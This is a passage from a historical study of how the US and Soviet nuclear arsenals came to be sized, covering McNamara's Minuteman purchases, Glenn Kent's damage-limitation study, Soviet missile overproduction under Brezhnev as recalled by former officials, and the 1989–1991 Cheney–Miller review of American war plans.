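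| Minutemen | Expected conditions: population killed | Expected conditions: industry destroyed | Pessimistic conditions: population killed | Pessimistic conditions: industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |

Under expected conditions, the United States could meet the standard without any Minuteman missiles. The whole Minuteman force was insurance against pessimistic conditions, and about 1,000 missiles were enough for that. Kaysen had pointed out how unlikely the pessimistic case was. It required six separate things to go wrong, and even if each had a 50 per cent chance, all six would happen together only once in 64 times. This assumes that the six were independent, but a general misjudgement of Soviet technology might have made several go wrong at once.

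The standard may have been set partly to fit the force. In the August version of these estimates, 1,200 Minutemen would kill 30 per cent of the population and destroy 51 per cent of industry in the pessimistic case, almost exactly what the standard required. By November, under more favourable estimates, 1,000 could meet the standard, but McNamara was still proposing 1,200.

Gordon recommended slowing the programme and listed the arguments against doing so. One was that it would be difficult to persuade Congress and the public to accept a military budget that, for the first time, included no further build-up of strategic forces. Another was that McNamara had already cut the Air Force's proposal substantially and obtained the agreement of the other Chiefs. Major W. Y. Smith had raised a similar political worry in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, where he suggested that the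 coming election year would be a bad time to educate the world in new military thinking.

These documents record what close advisers feared and suspected, and none is an admission by McNamara or Kennedy. Kaysen called his explanation only one possible reading. But four officials with different responsibilities privately described political constraints on the number of missiles. Their testimony suggests that McNamara and Kennedy's own worst-case standard explains most of the Minuteman force, and that politics explains perhaps the last few hundred missiles, or more if McNamara chose the standard to fit a number he already had.

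McNamara had better information than any previous defence secretary and knew what a smaller force could do, but he still bought extra missiles to avoid conflict with the services and Congress. This differs from the agency slack in Niskanen's model, because an agent with enough political support can influence the size of the force without hiding anything. Congress was also one of the military's principals and had the authority to decide how many missiles to fund, so some of what looks like giving in to the Air Force was deference to elected politicians who wanted more missiles.

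### Kent's study of limiting damage

Damage limitation still had a serious argument in its favour. Smith calculated from Defense Department figures that raising the force from 950 to 1,400 Minutemen would cost about $2.7 billion and, if the United States struck first, save 45 million American and West European lives, at about $60 a life. He thought it somewhat absurd to choose a force this way, but anyone who accepted the method would find it worth buying more missiles long after the returns had begun to diminish. The calculation left out how the Soviet Union would respond.

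Glenn Kent included the Soviet response in his analysis. By 1964 he was an Air Force brigadier general working for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's civilian head of research and engineering. He spent about a year comparing five ways to reduce the damage from a Soviet attack: attacking Soviet missiles and bombers at their bases, hunting submarines, shooting down missiles, shooting down bombers, and building shelters. Brown showed the first results to McNamara, who ordered a full study with representatives from each service.

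Kent's team divided the United States into circles about five miles in radius, each roughly the area that a one-megaton bomb would destroy, and ranked them by population and by manufacturing. They assumed that the Soviet Union would aim each missile where it would do the most damage, and that it would adjust its attack to the defences the Americans built. Kent explains that without the second assumption, the study would have overstated the value of the defences.

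The team then drew a curve for each programme showing how many more Americans would survive as spending on it rose, and each curve flattened out. If the next billion dollars would save two million people when spent on shelters but only one million when spent on submarine hunting, it made sense to move money to shelters until the two returns were equal. Balancing all five programmes this way was the cheapest way to reach any chosen level of survival.

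The United States would have to spend $28 billion to save 70 per cent of its population. The best division was about $12.8 billion for missile defence, $6 billion for offensive forces, $5.2 billion for civil defence, $3 billion for bomber defence and $1 billion for hunting submarines. Even a government determined to limit damage would therefore have spent only about a fifth of the money on offensive forces, which the Air Force was using that goal to justify.

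Kent also compared American spending with what it would cost the Soviet Union to offset it. The published study gave ratios of American to Soviet costs of 0.8 at 70 per cent survival and 1.7 at 90 per cent. The lower ratio seems to compare total costs, since $28 billion in American spending divided by the $37 billion cost of the Soviet forces in the example is about 0.76. Taken at face value, it meant that saving 70 per cent of Americans would cost less than the Soviet forces that threatened them.

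The team realised belatedly that it had converted Soviet costs at the official exchange rate, which made Soviet missiles look too expensive. When it assumed that they cost about as much as American ones, the estimated cost to the United States of offsetting each extra $1 billion of Soviet missile spending rose to roughly $2 billion to keep 70 per cent of Americans alive, and probably $6 billion to keep 90 per cent alive. Kent says that McNamara saw the revised figures, but Kent was recalling them more than 40 years later and had lost many of the graphs. The case against damage limitation at the 70 per cent level depends on that correction, whereas the published figures were already unfavourable at 90 per cent.

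The Air Force's representative, a two-star general who outranked Kent, objected in particular to the number of Minutemen the study assigned to Soviet silos. Enthoven had wanted to assign none, because most of the silos would be empty by the time the United States retaliated. Kent persuaded him to assign one warhead per silo, arguing that this was worthwhile even if only a fifth of the silos still held missiles. The general wanted two, and argued that each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, not the 60 per cent Kent had used.

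The general undermined his case for more Minutemen by choosing a figure that made the missile look better. He did not notice that a better missile reduced the need for a second one. If one warhead has probability *p* of destroying a silo, a second adds *p*(1 − *p*), because it helps only when the first has failed. The second warhead adds 24 percentage points when *p* is 60 per cent, but only nine when *p* is 90 per cent.

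He complained to LeMay that Kent was "selling the Air Force down the river". LeMay opened a meeting on the charge by saying he meant to demote Kent to colonel. Kent explained the arithmetic and pointed out that he had raised the number of warheads per silo from zero to one, and LeMay ended the meeting without punishing him. This account is Kent's own and flatters him, but he did publish a study that weakened his service's best argument for more missiles, at some risk to his career. He was also working for a civilian at the time, and had less reason than the general to worry about what the Air Force would gain or lose.

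McNamara concluded from the study that limiting damage was a race the United States would probably not win and should avoid. He added that such a strategy would be hard to defend in public, because critics would point out that 70 per cent survival meant some 60 million dead. He instead proposed a treaty with the Soviet Union to restrict nationwide missile defences, which might lead to limits on offensive forces.

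Kent believed that his study had caused this change of policy, and remembered that damage limitation disappeared from the objectives in McNamara's 1964 memorandum on nuclear forces. He probably gave himself too much credit. McNamara had warned Kennedy in 1961 that the Soviet Union could cheaply defeat an attempt to disarm it, and assured destruction was already the main argument in his memoranda a year before Kent's study appeared in September 1964. The study provided cost estimates for what McNamara already suspected, and gave him a reason not to buy missile defences or shelters on a large scale either.

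### A new standard for buying and an old plan for war

McNamara changed the reason for buying missiles, but most of the missiles still pointed at military targets. The guidance for SIOP-63, which took effect in June 1962, replaced the single massive attack with five options, two for striking first on warning of a Soviet attack and three for retaliation. Only one of the five included cities. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018), the Joint Staff kept all five options in a June 1964 review and still gave first priority to Soviet nuclear forces. The military still had instructions to limit damage "to the maximum extent practicable". The guidance set a damage expectancy of 95 per cent for the most urgent targets and 90 per cent for the rest, though the Joint Staff admitted that aiming for such high figures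 might not be an efficient use of weapons.

One could conclude from this that McNamara never really gave up damage limitation. Kaplan reports that McNamara told President Johnson in a secret memorandum that assured destruction did not describe how the United States would use its weapons in a war. In Kaplan's view, the doctrine was a political device to curb the Air Force's demands.

But McNamara could consistently use damage limitation to choose targets without accepting it as a reason to buy more missiles. If the United States owned 1,000 missiles for retaliation, it could aim some of them at bomber bases at no extra cost, and might save lives if war came. Buying another 1,000 for the same purpose would lead the Soviet Union to buy more as well. His position was consistent whether or not damage limitation was ever a reasonable aim, which scholars still dispute.

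The arrangement left the Air Force with conflicting instructions. An honest general who had orders to limit damage as far as practicable, but a force sized for destroying cities, would have to report a shortage. McNamara's change in his standard for buying is therefore not enough alone to make the Air Force's later requests disobedient. His limit also did not hold for long in practice, since by Kaplan's account the generals accepted a ceiling of 1,000 Minutemen only in return for missiles that could carry several warheads each.

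McNamara also passed up a chance to have the war plan independently checked. In the second half of the 1960s, three of his analysts visited Omaha and criticised about ten of the planners' assumptions. They recommended a thorough review, and McNamara told the Air Force that he had little choice but to order one. General John McConnell, LeMay's successor, believed that the analysts really wanted to take the planning away from Omaha. He persuaded McNamara to let Kent, who was running the Air Force's studies office, examine their report first. McConnell told Kent to find serious flaws in the report, but Brown, by then secretary of the Air Force, told Kent there was to be no whitewash.

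Kent picked one criticism he was sure he could rebut. The planners had assigned 200 warheads to about 40 suspected missile defence sites around Tallinn in Estonia, which the analysts had called "ridiculous". Kent assumed that each site had 15 interceptors with an 80 per cent chance of success, and that the United States attacked with 1,000 warheads. If the United States aimed none at the defence sites, 520 would reach their other targets. If it aimed 160 at the sites, 696 of the rest would get through, and if it aimed 200, 694 would. The planners' figure was therefore close to the best possible on those assumptions, although Kent conceded that they had reached it by applying their usual 90 per cent standard, not by this reasoning.

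Kent expected the analysts to question the figure of 15 interceptors per site, because a smaller number would have justified fewer warheads. They declined to get into "a numbers game", and the report went no further. Kent had not tried to answer every criticism, and wrote that it would have been very difficult to show convincingly that everything the planners did was correct. He was now working for the Air Force and used sound arithmetic to protect it from a review, though a few years earlier, while working for Brown in McNamara's office, he had angered his own service by accepting what his equally sound calculations showed.

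## Soviet missile production under Brezhnev

McNamara bought more missiles than his own calculations required, but he had the information and the authority to buy fewer. By contrast, former Soviet officials say that under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Communist Party from 1964 until his death in 1982, factories delivered missiles the armed forces had never ordered, and that for several years nobody at the top was fit to stop them. Their testimony is the best evidence from either country that institutions enlarged an arsenal for their own benefit.

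Most of the evidence comes from John Hines, a former US Army officer who had spent about nine years in Washington analysing the Soviet military. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, reported the results to the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which had commissioned the study from the contractor BDM. Hines (1995) presented much the same findings in his doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*. The two works use the same interviews, so they amount to one source.

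The record covers 22 Soviet officers, officials and analysts, and seven Americans. Where he could, Hines asked everyone the same questions, interviewed people away from their colleagues, and went back to the best informed over several years. He had to rely on their memories because the Soviet defence archives for the years after 1963 were still almost entirely closed. Hines and colleagues explain that many of the men disliked tape recorders, so some of the records are summaries that the interviewer wrote from notes or memory.

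### Who decided what to build

The table sets out the main bodies and how they worked in practice, according to the witnesses in Hines's thesis.

| Body | Formal role | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo | Took the Communist Party's final decisions | Approved what a few senior members had already settled |
| Defence Council | Ruled on defence questions, with eight to ten members under Brezhnev | Met about three times a year and rarely changed what came before it |
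| Military-Industrial Commission | Coordinated weapons development and production | Largely dictated which weapons the services received, and how many |
| Defence Industry Department of the party's Central Committee | Supervised military industry for the party | Had the largest say over purchases and pressed for more output |
| Design bureaus | Developed missiles and other weapons | Competed for orders, and often all won |
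| General Staff | Planned for war and advised on the forces it would take | Usually lost its arguments with industry |
| Armed services | Operated the weapons | Took much of what industry offered |

Dmitri Ustinov had more influence over this system than anyone else. He had run arms production during the Second World War, became the party secretary for defence industry in 1965, and was defence minister from 1976 until his death in 1984. He therefore took charge of buying weapons after a career spent producing them. In 1976, the office that ordered weapons moved out of the General Staff with his approval.

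General Andriian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff for 26 years, told Hines that Ustinov was client, contractor and customer all at once. Ustinov's predecessor, Marshal Andrei Grechko, had refused weapons that fell short of their specifications, but Ustinov would scold the industrialists and then give in. General Makhmut Gareev, also of the General Staff, thought the appointment helped for the first year or so because Ustinov could get things done, but then the officers realised they "had been taken over by the enemy".

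Brezhnev was in no condition to restrain him. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, wrote in a memoir quoted by Hines that Brezhnev stopped working altogether in 1976 after a serious illness but chaired the Politburo for six more years. Akhromeev attended many of its later meetings and watched elderly members approve important decisions without examining them.

Brezhnev had begun to withdraw from nuclear planning even earlier. Danilevich stood near him during a 1972 exercise in which officers explained that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. His hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether it was really only an exercise. Danilevich said that the political leaders never took part in another.

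American planners had some freedom to pursue their own interests because secrecy and technical complexity hid their work from presidents. Soviet institutions had more because the Politburo had stopped scrutinizing their work. It approved everything, so it did not impose even the loose limit that the legislature sets in Niskanen's model.

However, Brezhnev's incapacity came too late to explain the whole build-up. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who tested missiles and nuclear weapons for more than 25 years, said in an interview in Hines's record that the Soviet Union already had 2,558 launchers by 1975, compared with 1,710 for the United States. Brezhnev was still more or less able to work when the Soviet Union took that lead, though his later absence may explain why production continued.

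### Missiles the services did not order

In Hines's record, Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Central Committee's Defence Industry Department, recounted how Aleksandr Makarov, who ran a large missile factory in Ukraine, asked Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what he would do with them, Makarov replied, "But if you don't, how will I feed the working class?" Ustinov took them, although the army did not really need them.

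According to Kataev, the navy's submarines carried about 0.7 of a basic load of long-range missiles, a basic load being the standard set for the fleet. He thought 1.5 loads would have been plenty, including missiles for testing, but at various times the country had four or five, and eight of one type. When he reported such waste to his superiors, they told him not to concern himself with it.

In 1991, Efim Liuboshits, an analyst at the main research institute of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, wrote in the army newspaper about a similar surplus. According to Hines, Liuboshits wrote that studies in 1979 had found ten times as many missiles in storage as alert duty required. Industry had delivered the extra missiles without orders from the Ministry of Defence.

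Kalashnikov's production figures are consistent with this. He said that from 1969 the Soviet Union made 540 to 570 missiles a year and the United States 280 to 300. So Soviet factories produced nearly twice as many missiles for about one and a half times as many launchers. The problem extended to conventional weapons. Colonel Petr Lapunov of the General Staff complained that the army had to take thousands of tanks it had neither ordered nor needed.

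Makarov's case is stronger evidence of self-interest than anything about the US Strategic Air Command, which could give a military reason for the bombs it requested. Makarov gave no military reason for his missiles, and the minister who accepted them could not think of one.

One could still argue that Makarov was loyally serving a different goal, employment. Soviet leaders wanted people to have jobs, and the large missile enterprises employed between 10,000 and 45,000 people each. The missiles he built beyond what defence required may have served that goal. But missiles were an odd way to provide jobs when, by Kataev's figures, the defence plants already used about 40 per cent of their capacity to make civilian goods.

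The surplus also explains less about the nuclear arsenal than the anecdotes suggest. A stored missile is no threat without a warhead and a launcher, and a separate ministry made the warheads. Kataev and Liuboshits describe an industry that wasted a great deal of money on missiles, but their figures do not show how many of the tens of thousands of Soviet warheads were unnecessary.

### Two missiles for the same job

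In July 1969 Brezhnev gathered 50 or 60 officials, officers and scientists in a forest clearing above Yalta to choose a new long-range missile. Two design bureaus had prepared rival versions to counter the American Minuteman. Vladimir Chelomei's missile, later known in the West as the SS-19, carried six warheads. Mikhail Yangel's, the SS-17, carried four but was more likely to survive a nuclear attack.

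General Igor Illarionov, Ustinov's aide, took notes at the meeting, and his account is in Hines's record. Grechko and most of the officers wanted Chelomei's missile. Ustinov preferred Yangel's, as did Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who argued that only a force able to retaliate after an attack would deter the United States. One general asked Brezhnev "since when have the industrialists begun to dictate to us" which weapons to buy. Brezhnev was upset that Grechko and Ustinov had not settled the matter beforehand, and he let both missiles go into production. Illarionov thought Brezhnev was indecisive and did not want to quarrel with his closest friends. Grechko was still unhappy with the written decision, and when an official brought it to his country house for him to sign, he left by the back door and stayed away for several hours.

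A careful government might well pay two bureaus to develop prototypes of the same kind of missile in case one failed. Yangel had tested a mobile missile in 1968 with terrible results, including a massive explosion. But once both designs worked, producing both mainly benefited the bureaus and their factories.

The Soviet Union repeatedly built different missiles for the same mission. General Nikolai Kravets of the Strategic Rocket Forces told Hines that the country at one point fielded up to 12 types of ICBM. Kataev counted more than ten missiles with the same mission and called the process an internal arms race. Duplication did not necessarily increase the total number of missiles, since two designs could share a single order, but it left more factories that needed work when the order ran out.

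Kalashnikov repeatedly proposed cutting the number of missile types to two or three. He said he was always asked in reply what would happen to the workers if one of the bureaus closed. Hines writes that Ustinov rejected the proposal on these grounds, but the record of Kalashnikov's interview does not name Ustinov.

At the Yalta meeting, the most powerful industrialist in the country wanted the missile with fewer warheads, while the generals wanted the one with more. This does not fit well with an account of greedy industrialists and sensible soldiers. Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the missile industry's main research institute, remembered a similar argument in 1966. A deputy defence minister defended the army's poorly protected silos by saying that the savings had paid for 72 more missiles. Mozzhorin retorted that building the silos of wood would have paid for many more. Kataev, who blamed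 industry for a great deal, said that the army and industry shared an interest in producing ever more weapons.

A determined defence minister could also block a weapon that industry wanted. When a scientific committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces endorsed mobile missiles, Grechko disbanded the committee and cancelled the programme. Kataev thought this delayed mobile missiles by 10 to 12 years. Gareev, however, cited them as a weapon that industry had forced on the Ministry of Defence. Both men could be right, since Grechko died in 1976 and Ustinov, who favoured mobile missiles, succeeded him.

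Illarionov recalled that by 1980 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the General Staff, was arguing for cutting strategic forces and strengthening conventional ones. Ustinov dismissed him in 1984, although Illarionov thought their differences were mainly personal. Ogarkov's proposal is some evidence that the military did not want everything industry made. But he was also asking to move money to the forces he cared about most, as the US Navy had done with its small target list.

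### Fear of attack and the wish to be ahead

The same witnesses also gave military reasons, unrelated to jobs, for a large force. Almost all the Soviet interviewees told Hines that the United States had seemed to be preparing to strike first. They pointed to the growing accuracy of American missiles, which would be most useful against Soviet missiles still in their silos. They also thought American silos were badly protected, which suggested a first strike because missiles that cannot survive an attack are useful mainly to the side that fires first. Their fear drew on the memory of Germany's surprise invasion in June 1941.

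Viktor Surikov, who had spent 30 years building and testing missiles, told Hines that the United States planned to strike first in a crisis to limit the damage to itself, and that anyone who denied this was either ignorant or lying. Hines admitted that American analysts had studied the advantages of striking first. Surikov said the Soviet Union also planned to strike first if it had to, because its leaders doubted that their missiles and communications would work after an attack.

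The fear had some basis. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that the American war plan would not have reassured Soviet planners, because it consistently kept the option to strike first on warning of an attack.

Danilevich said that despite the propaganda, the General Staff did not really believe the United States would start a war. Mozzhorin said that nobody seriously expected one after about 1965, when the Soviet Union had enough ICBMs. These statements do not show that the fear of attack was insincere, because an officer could agree with them and still think it his duty to prepare for the worst.

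Fear of a first strike explains some purchases better than others. Kalashnikov calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after an all-out American attack, while two research institutes put the figure at 6 and 10 per cent. Kalashnikov blamed the weak command and communications system, which had a single military cable between Moscow and the Far East. If the country had 1,000 missiles and could launch 20 of them after an attack, another 1,000 missiles would add 20 launches. Better communications that raised the share from 2 to 10 per cent would add 80. An institution mainly concerned with retaliation would have put communications first, and Kalashnikov called the Soviet pursuit of numbers mechanistic and wasteful.

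Still, some officers sincerely believed in building more missiles. Opponents of stronger silos told Mozzhorin that the same money would buy more missiles, which would improve the chances of some surviving. Grechko had also planned to use his missiles before American ones could destroy them, so protecting them would have been a waste.

The wish not to fall behind explains more of the build-up. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had of course sought superiority, "just like you did", and that for a long time it did so mainly by building more. Vitalii Tsygichko, who ran a department that modelled warfare for the General Staff, told Hines that the political leaders, supported by the Military-Industrial Commission, set out to gain superiority once they had drawn level in the early 1970s. If so, no fixed number of missiles could have met the leaders' goal, and the factories were serving them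 faithfully when they built much of what was deployed. The goal does not explain why the factories also built missiles that went into warehouses.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Most of the officers spoke as the Soviet Union was collapsing or soon afterwards. Military spending had helped ruin its economy, so they had good reason to say that somebody else had insisted on the weapons. Ustinov had been dead for years and could not dispute their accounts.

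The officers' complaints are more credible because Kataev and Boris Strogonov, who had both worked in the party department that promoted arms production, agreed with them. Strogonov said that the Military-Industrial Commission had too much power and kept obsolete missiles in production. Neither man had an obvious reason to invent a story that reflected badly on his own department.

However, the witnesses were not fully independent of one another. Hines thanks Kataev and Surikov for helping to arrange several important interviews and for guiding him through the Soviet decision system. Both belonged to INOBIS, a Moscow institute, and Surikov was its president. INOBIS staff recorded some of the most important testimony themselves, including Kataev's story about Makarov and Kalashnikov's about the workers. Liuboshits had published his account separately, but he came from the Strategic Rocket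 Forces and might have wanted to blame industry too.

The witnesses' memories were another problem. Kataev insisted that the American MX missile programme, which began in the 1970s, had started in 1963, and he stood by this when Hines corrected him. The witnesses also disagreed about "Dead Hand", a system meant to launch missiles automatically if an attack had killed the leadership. According to Burr and Savranskaya, several of them said it had gone into service. Surikov, who said he had designed it, maintained that its automatic trigger was never built. Since the witnesses disagreed about whether such a system existed, they may also be unreliable about who won an argument in 1969.

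They also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves, about who had the power. Danilevich complained about industry's influence, but he also said that the General Staff developed most military-technical programmes and that its opinion was decisive when leaders adopted them. Tsygichko told Hines in 1990 that the Politburo left all decisions on buying weapons to the Ministry of Defence. A year later he said that Americans had overestimated the General Staff and that the party's defence industry officials really set military policy. This may be partly because Ustinov, an industrialist, ran the ministry from 1976.

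Tsygichko also accused the generals of self-interest. In 1973 he told Marshal Viktor Kulikov, then chief of the General Staff, that nuclear strikes on every NATO airfield would badly contaminate Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. Kulikov ordered him to change the findings or retire. Tsygichko refused and kept his job, but his superiors restricted access to the study so tightly that it never affected routine exercises. He believed the generals knew he was right but feared deep cuts in spending and the loss of thousands of officers' posts. If he was right about their motives, the military also had some freedom to serve its own interests, and used it to keep an inconvenient study from people who might have acted on it.

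Andrew Marshall, who directed the Office of Net Assessment and sponsored the BDM study, wrote in a September 1995 memorandum that he was not entirely satisfied with its findings. He also noted that Hines had left BDM before finishing the report. Burr and Savranskaya think Marshall was unconvinced that industry determined the size of Soviet forces, though they acknowledge that he did not specify what he found incomplete. His doubts are weak evidence without an explanation, but they carry some weight because he had studied the Soviet military for decades and had no apparent reason to play down a finding his office had paid for.

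The testimony is most convincing on the narrower points. Several people who had worked in different institutions described surplus missiles and the simultaneous production of rival designs, and some of them were criticising their own side. The claim that industry decided the overall size of the force depends much more on contested memories of who deferred to whom, and the evidence that Grechko and the political leaders also wanted large numbers of missiles counts against it.

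### Whether the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States

Hines concludes that Soviet force building responded little to American actions, and that the Soviet Union would probably have gone on building even if the United States had stopped modernising its weapons. If he is right, models in which each rival arms in response to the other would describe only the American half of the nuclear race. The United States would also have been responding to a misreading, since Hines thinks that American analysts saw a military plan behind missiles that factories kept producing largely because they needed the work.

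He applies this mainly to quantity. The Soviet Union followed the American lead in technology. For example, it quickly developed missiles with several independently aimed warheads after the United States did. It also built a space shuttle, over the objections of the Ministry of Defence, because its leaders wrongly assumed the American one was a military system.

Some American officials had reached a similar view. James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, told Hines that the Soviet Union probably would not have cut back if the United States had, although he thought the Cuban missile crisis had spurred the Soviet build-up.

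But Hines also says that the Soviet Union strained its economy by trying to make up for better American weapons with more of its own. If so, the quantity was partly a reaction to American weapons. The pursuit of superiority raises a similar problem for his argument. Leaders who wanted to be ahead might have kept building after the Americans stopped, as he predicts, but they would have done so to reach a goal they had chosen, and they would have measured their progress against the American force.

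Danilevich's account of the 1970s is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the missile industry ignored the outside world. He said that the first strategic arms agreement with the United States, in 1972, led the Soviet Union to freeze its strategic programmes, and that serious building resumed in 1975 and 1976, mainly from a desire to get ahead of the Americans. If the build-up had depended only on the needs of Soviet factories, the agreement should not have interrupted it. The two accounts could both be true if the freeze applied to missiles in service while the factories kept producing missiles for storage, which would help explain the enormous stocks that Liuboshits reported for 1979. The number of missiles ready to fire would then have depended partly on the United States, and the number in storage mainly on the factories.

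## The review that halved American warhead requirements, 1989–1991

From November 1989 to May 1991, according to GAO, a small team of American civilians and officers reworked the war planners' calculations while the president's broad instructions stayed in force. The new team started from largely the same goals as the planners and concluded that about half the weapons would be enough, which makes the review the nearest thing to an experiment in the history of the build-up. The Soviet witnesses who argued that their country had built too many missiles had to rely on memory.

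### How Cheney sent Miller to Omaha

The fullest account comes from Kaplan, who based it almost entirely on interviews. In 1989 a SAC general briefed Dick Cheney, the new defence secretary, on the latest war plan. Cheney had asked Franklin Miller, his civilian assistant on strategic weapons, to sit in. (He is not the Gerry Miller who represented the Navy in Omaha in 1960.) Miller had read years of classified documents explaining why presidents wanted limited options, and he noticed that the briefing mentioned none. Both men noticed that the plan aimed 725 nuclear weapons at the Soviet transport network, and Cheney asked why. The general shrugged and said he would get back to him, but never did. Cheney then sent Miller to Omaha and told SAC to let him see everything.

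Cheney gave his own account in a March 2000 interview for the Miller Center's *Presidential Oral Histories*. He had spent a day at SAC's headquarters and learned that officers normally showed civilian leaders what share of each category of target the plan would destroy. He asked instead how many weapons would land within ten miles of the centre of Kiev, and found the answer "mind-boggling". Earlier civilians had tried to review the plan and failed, he said, because no secretary had been willing to drive the system. Cheney spent a good deal of his own time on the review and recruited General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Lee Butler, then on the Joint Staff.

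Participants disagreed about whose idea the review was. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* quoted a former senior military official as saying that military leaders had asked for it because American nuclear forces had "grown almost mindlessly". When Cheney's interviewer mentioned a claim that SAC had started it, Cheney chuckled. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if those military leaders were on the Joint Staff, where Butler had been pushing for reform and officers had no bombers of their own to protect.

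Kaplan goes too far in writing that this was the first time any official from Washington had truly scrutinized the plan, because Kistiakowsky's team had examined the first plan in 1960. According to the National Security Archive, a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, dates a major reform of the war plans to 1985–1988, before Cheney took office. The documentary, which drew on interviews with Miller and Butler, says the aim was to make the plans reflect what presidents had actually ordered.

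### Tanks, steel mills and a useless missile defence

One part of the plan called for destroying the Soviet tank army. According to Kaplan, the planners had aimed weapons at the tanks, the factory that built them, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed ore for the mill, and the mine that produced the ore.

The plan's structure helps explain this. GAO lists four broad categories of target: nuclear forces, leadership, other military forces, and the industry and economy that supported the war. Tank storage yards came under other military forces, tank factories under industry, and basic steel under the economy. A planner working on one category at a time could cover it properly without noticing that the weapons colleagues had assigned elsewhere would already stop the tanks. Cheney told the Miller Center there had been little coordination across categories.

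In an invented example, tank production depends on a chain of five sites, each weapon has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the guidance requires a 90 per cent chance of success. A planner who applies that standard to every site needs two weapons for each, or ten in all. If the planner applies it to the whole chain instead, two weapons are enough, one on each of two sites, because there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one will destroy its target and break the chain. In reality a factory might have several suppliers, so the planner would have to find the links that everything else depended on. Some of SAC's own analysts had already used a method called nodal analysis to show that a few well-placed warheads could cripple a supply system, and had told their colleagues that the plan used more warheads than it needed.

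Cheney also questioned how the plan targeted the railways. Soviet and European railways use different gauges, so trains carrying troops west had to stop at a small number of transfer points. He asked why the plan did not simply destroy those. With accurate conventional missiles, the Pentagon had learned to look for such weak points, and he did not think the nuclear planners had caught up.

In the most extreme example, the planners had aimed 69 warheads at an old missile defence site outside Moscow. The site had 68 interceptors, and SAC's intelligence officers believed each was likely to shoot down an incoming warhead. Since the plan required near-certain destruction, the planners assigned the site one more warhead than it could intercept.

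That number resulted from a demand for near-certainty and from intelligence that overrated the defences. If each interceptor had an 80 per cent chance of success and the defenders spread them evenly over the attack, 37 warheads would have given a 93 per cent chance that at least one got through. The demand for near-certainty therefore accounts for the other 32. The remaining excess came from the intelligence. American inspectors found after the Cold War that the system was useless, in which case one or two warheads would have been plenty. Neither the planners nor Miller could have known this in 1989.

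### A staff that aimed every weapon it was given

During the talks on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), one of Miller's assistants asked an officer on the JSTPS whether the proposed cuts would leave SAC able to do its job. Kaplan reports that the officer said he did not do that sort of analysis. The staff was not allowed to set requirements or judge whether an attack with a given number of weapons would be militarily effective. It aimed all the weapons assigned to SAC at all the targets on the list.

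Kaplan concludes that the plan depended on the supply of weapons rather than the demand for them. Cheney similarly said that when the Air Force fielded 50 new Peacekeeper missiles with 500 warheads, somebody had to find targets for them. Over the years the planners "just added stuff", and nobody reviewed the total. A former Pentagon official complained to the Los Angeles Times that the planners seemed to have targeted "almost every telephone pole".

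The same general directed the JSTPS, which was barred from setting requirements, and commanded SAC, which did state them. This may have weakened what looks like a sensible safeguard, since a staff that finds uses for weapons should perhaps not also decide how many to buy. According to GAO, SAC began with the target list from the current war plan and adjusted it for the threats it expected. If 500 new warheads led the planners to add 300 minor sites to the list, SAC's next forecast could treat those sites as places the country needed to be able to hit. Retiring the warheads would then appear to leave a gap, even if no one had lied or broken a rule.

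Technical estimates could raise the requirement in the same way. GAO found that the government had repeatedly changed its estimates of how well some Soviet targets could withstand a blast, and that only one of the changes resulted from Soviet actions. A higher estimate lowered the expected damage, which officers could take as a reason to ask for more or better weapons.

In the 1980s the planners said they did not have enough warheads, even though they based their plans on the warheads available. The National Security Archive attributes this to their severe damage standards. A staff that must meet a very high standard for a very long list of targets can use every weapon it receives and still report a shortage.

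The shortage could also disappear quickly. By December 1989, the Joint Chiefs had calculated that they could cover every target under the coming treaty only if the Air Force got all 132 of its planned B-2 bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air-Launched Cruise Missiles Dispute Is Biggest Hurdle in U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1989). Congress was unlikely to pay for even half of them, and the Pentagon feared that some targets would go uncovered. The treaty would have allowed 8,500 to 9,500 weapons in practice. About a year and a half later, the Joint Chiefs endorsed a review that, by Kaplan's figures, put the requirement at fewer than 6,000.

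### Obedience, self-interest or narrow rules

The officer in Omaha was simply obeying orders. This fell short of faithful service, because no president wanted 69 warheads on a missile defence site for its own sake, but the officer's orders did not let him ask what the attack was for. The tank example is similar, since nobody had the job of asking whether all the categories made sense together. Miller came to see the whole plan, in Kaplan's words, as a "senseless aggregate of compartmentalized calculations". Of all the evidence in the American record, this best fits the idea that planners followed narrow rules and nobody checked the combined result.

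Self-interest is a better explanation for why the excess lasted. Cheney told the Miller Center that an officer who reaches four stars is in his last post, and that his peers judge him by what he does not lose. If destroying Kiev takes fewer weapons, the United States may also need fewer bombers, missiles and submarines, and no general wants to be the one who gave them up. Cheney thought the system was "geared to preserve platforms" rather than to choose targets well. He also had some sympathy for the officers, who had learned to hold on to what they had because Congress had so often promised new weapons and then cancelled them.

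This is a defence secretary's general view of senior officers, and he did not say that any particular general had protected the war plan to save his bombers. The SAC analysts who had found the excess provide more specific evidence, because their command had the information it needed to shorten the target list and did not do so. However, their superiors may have ignored them only because nobody had asked for a smaller plan.

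### Checking the drop from 12,000 to 5,888

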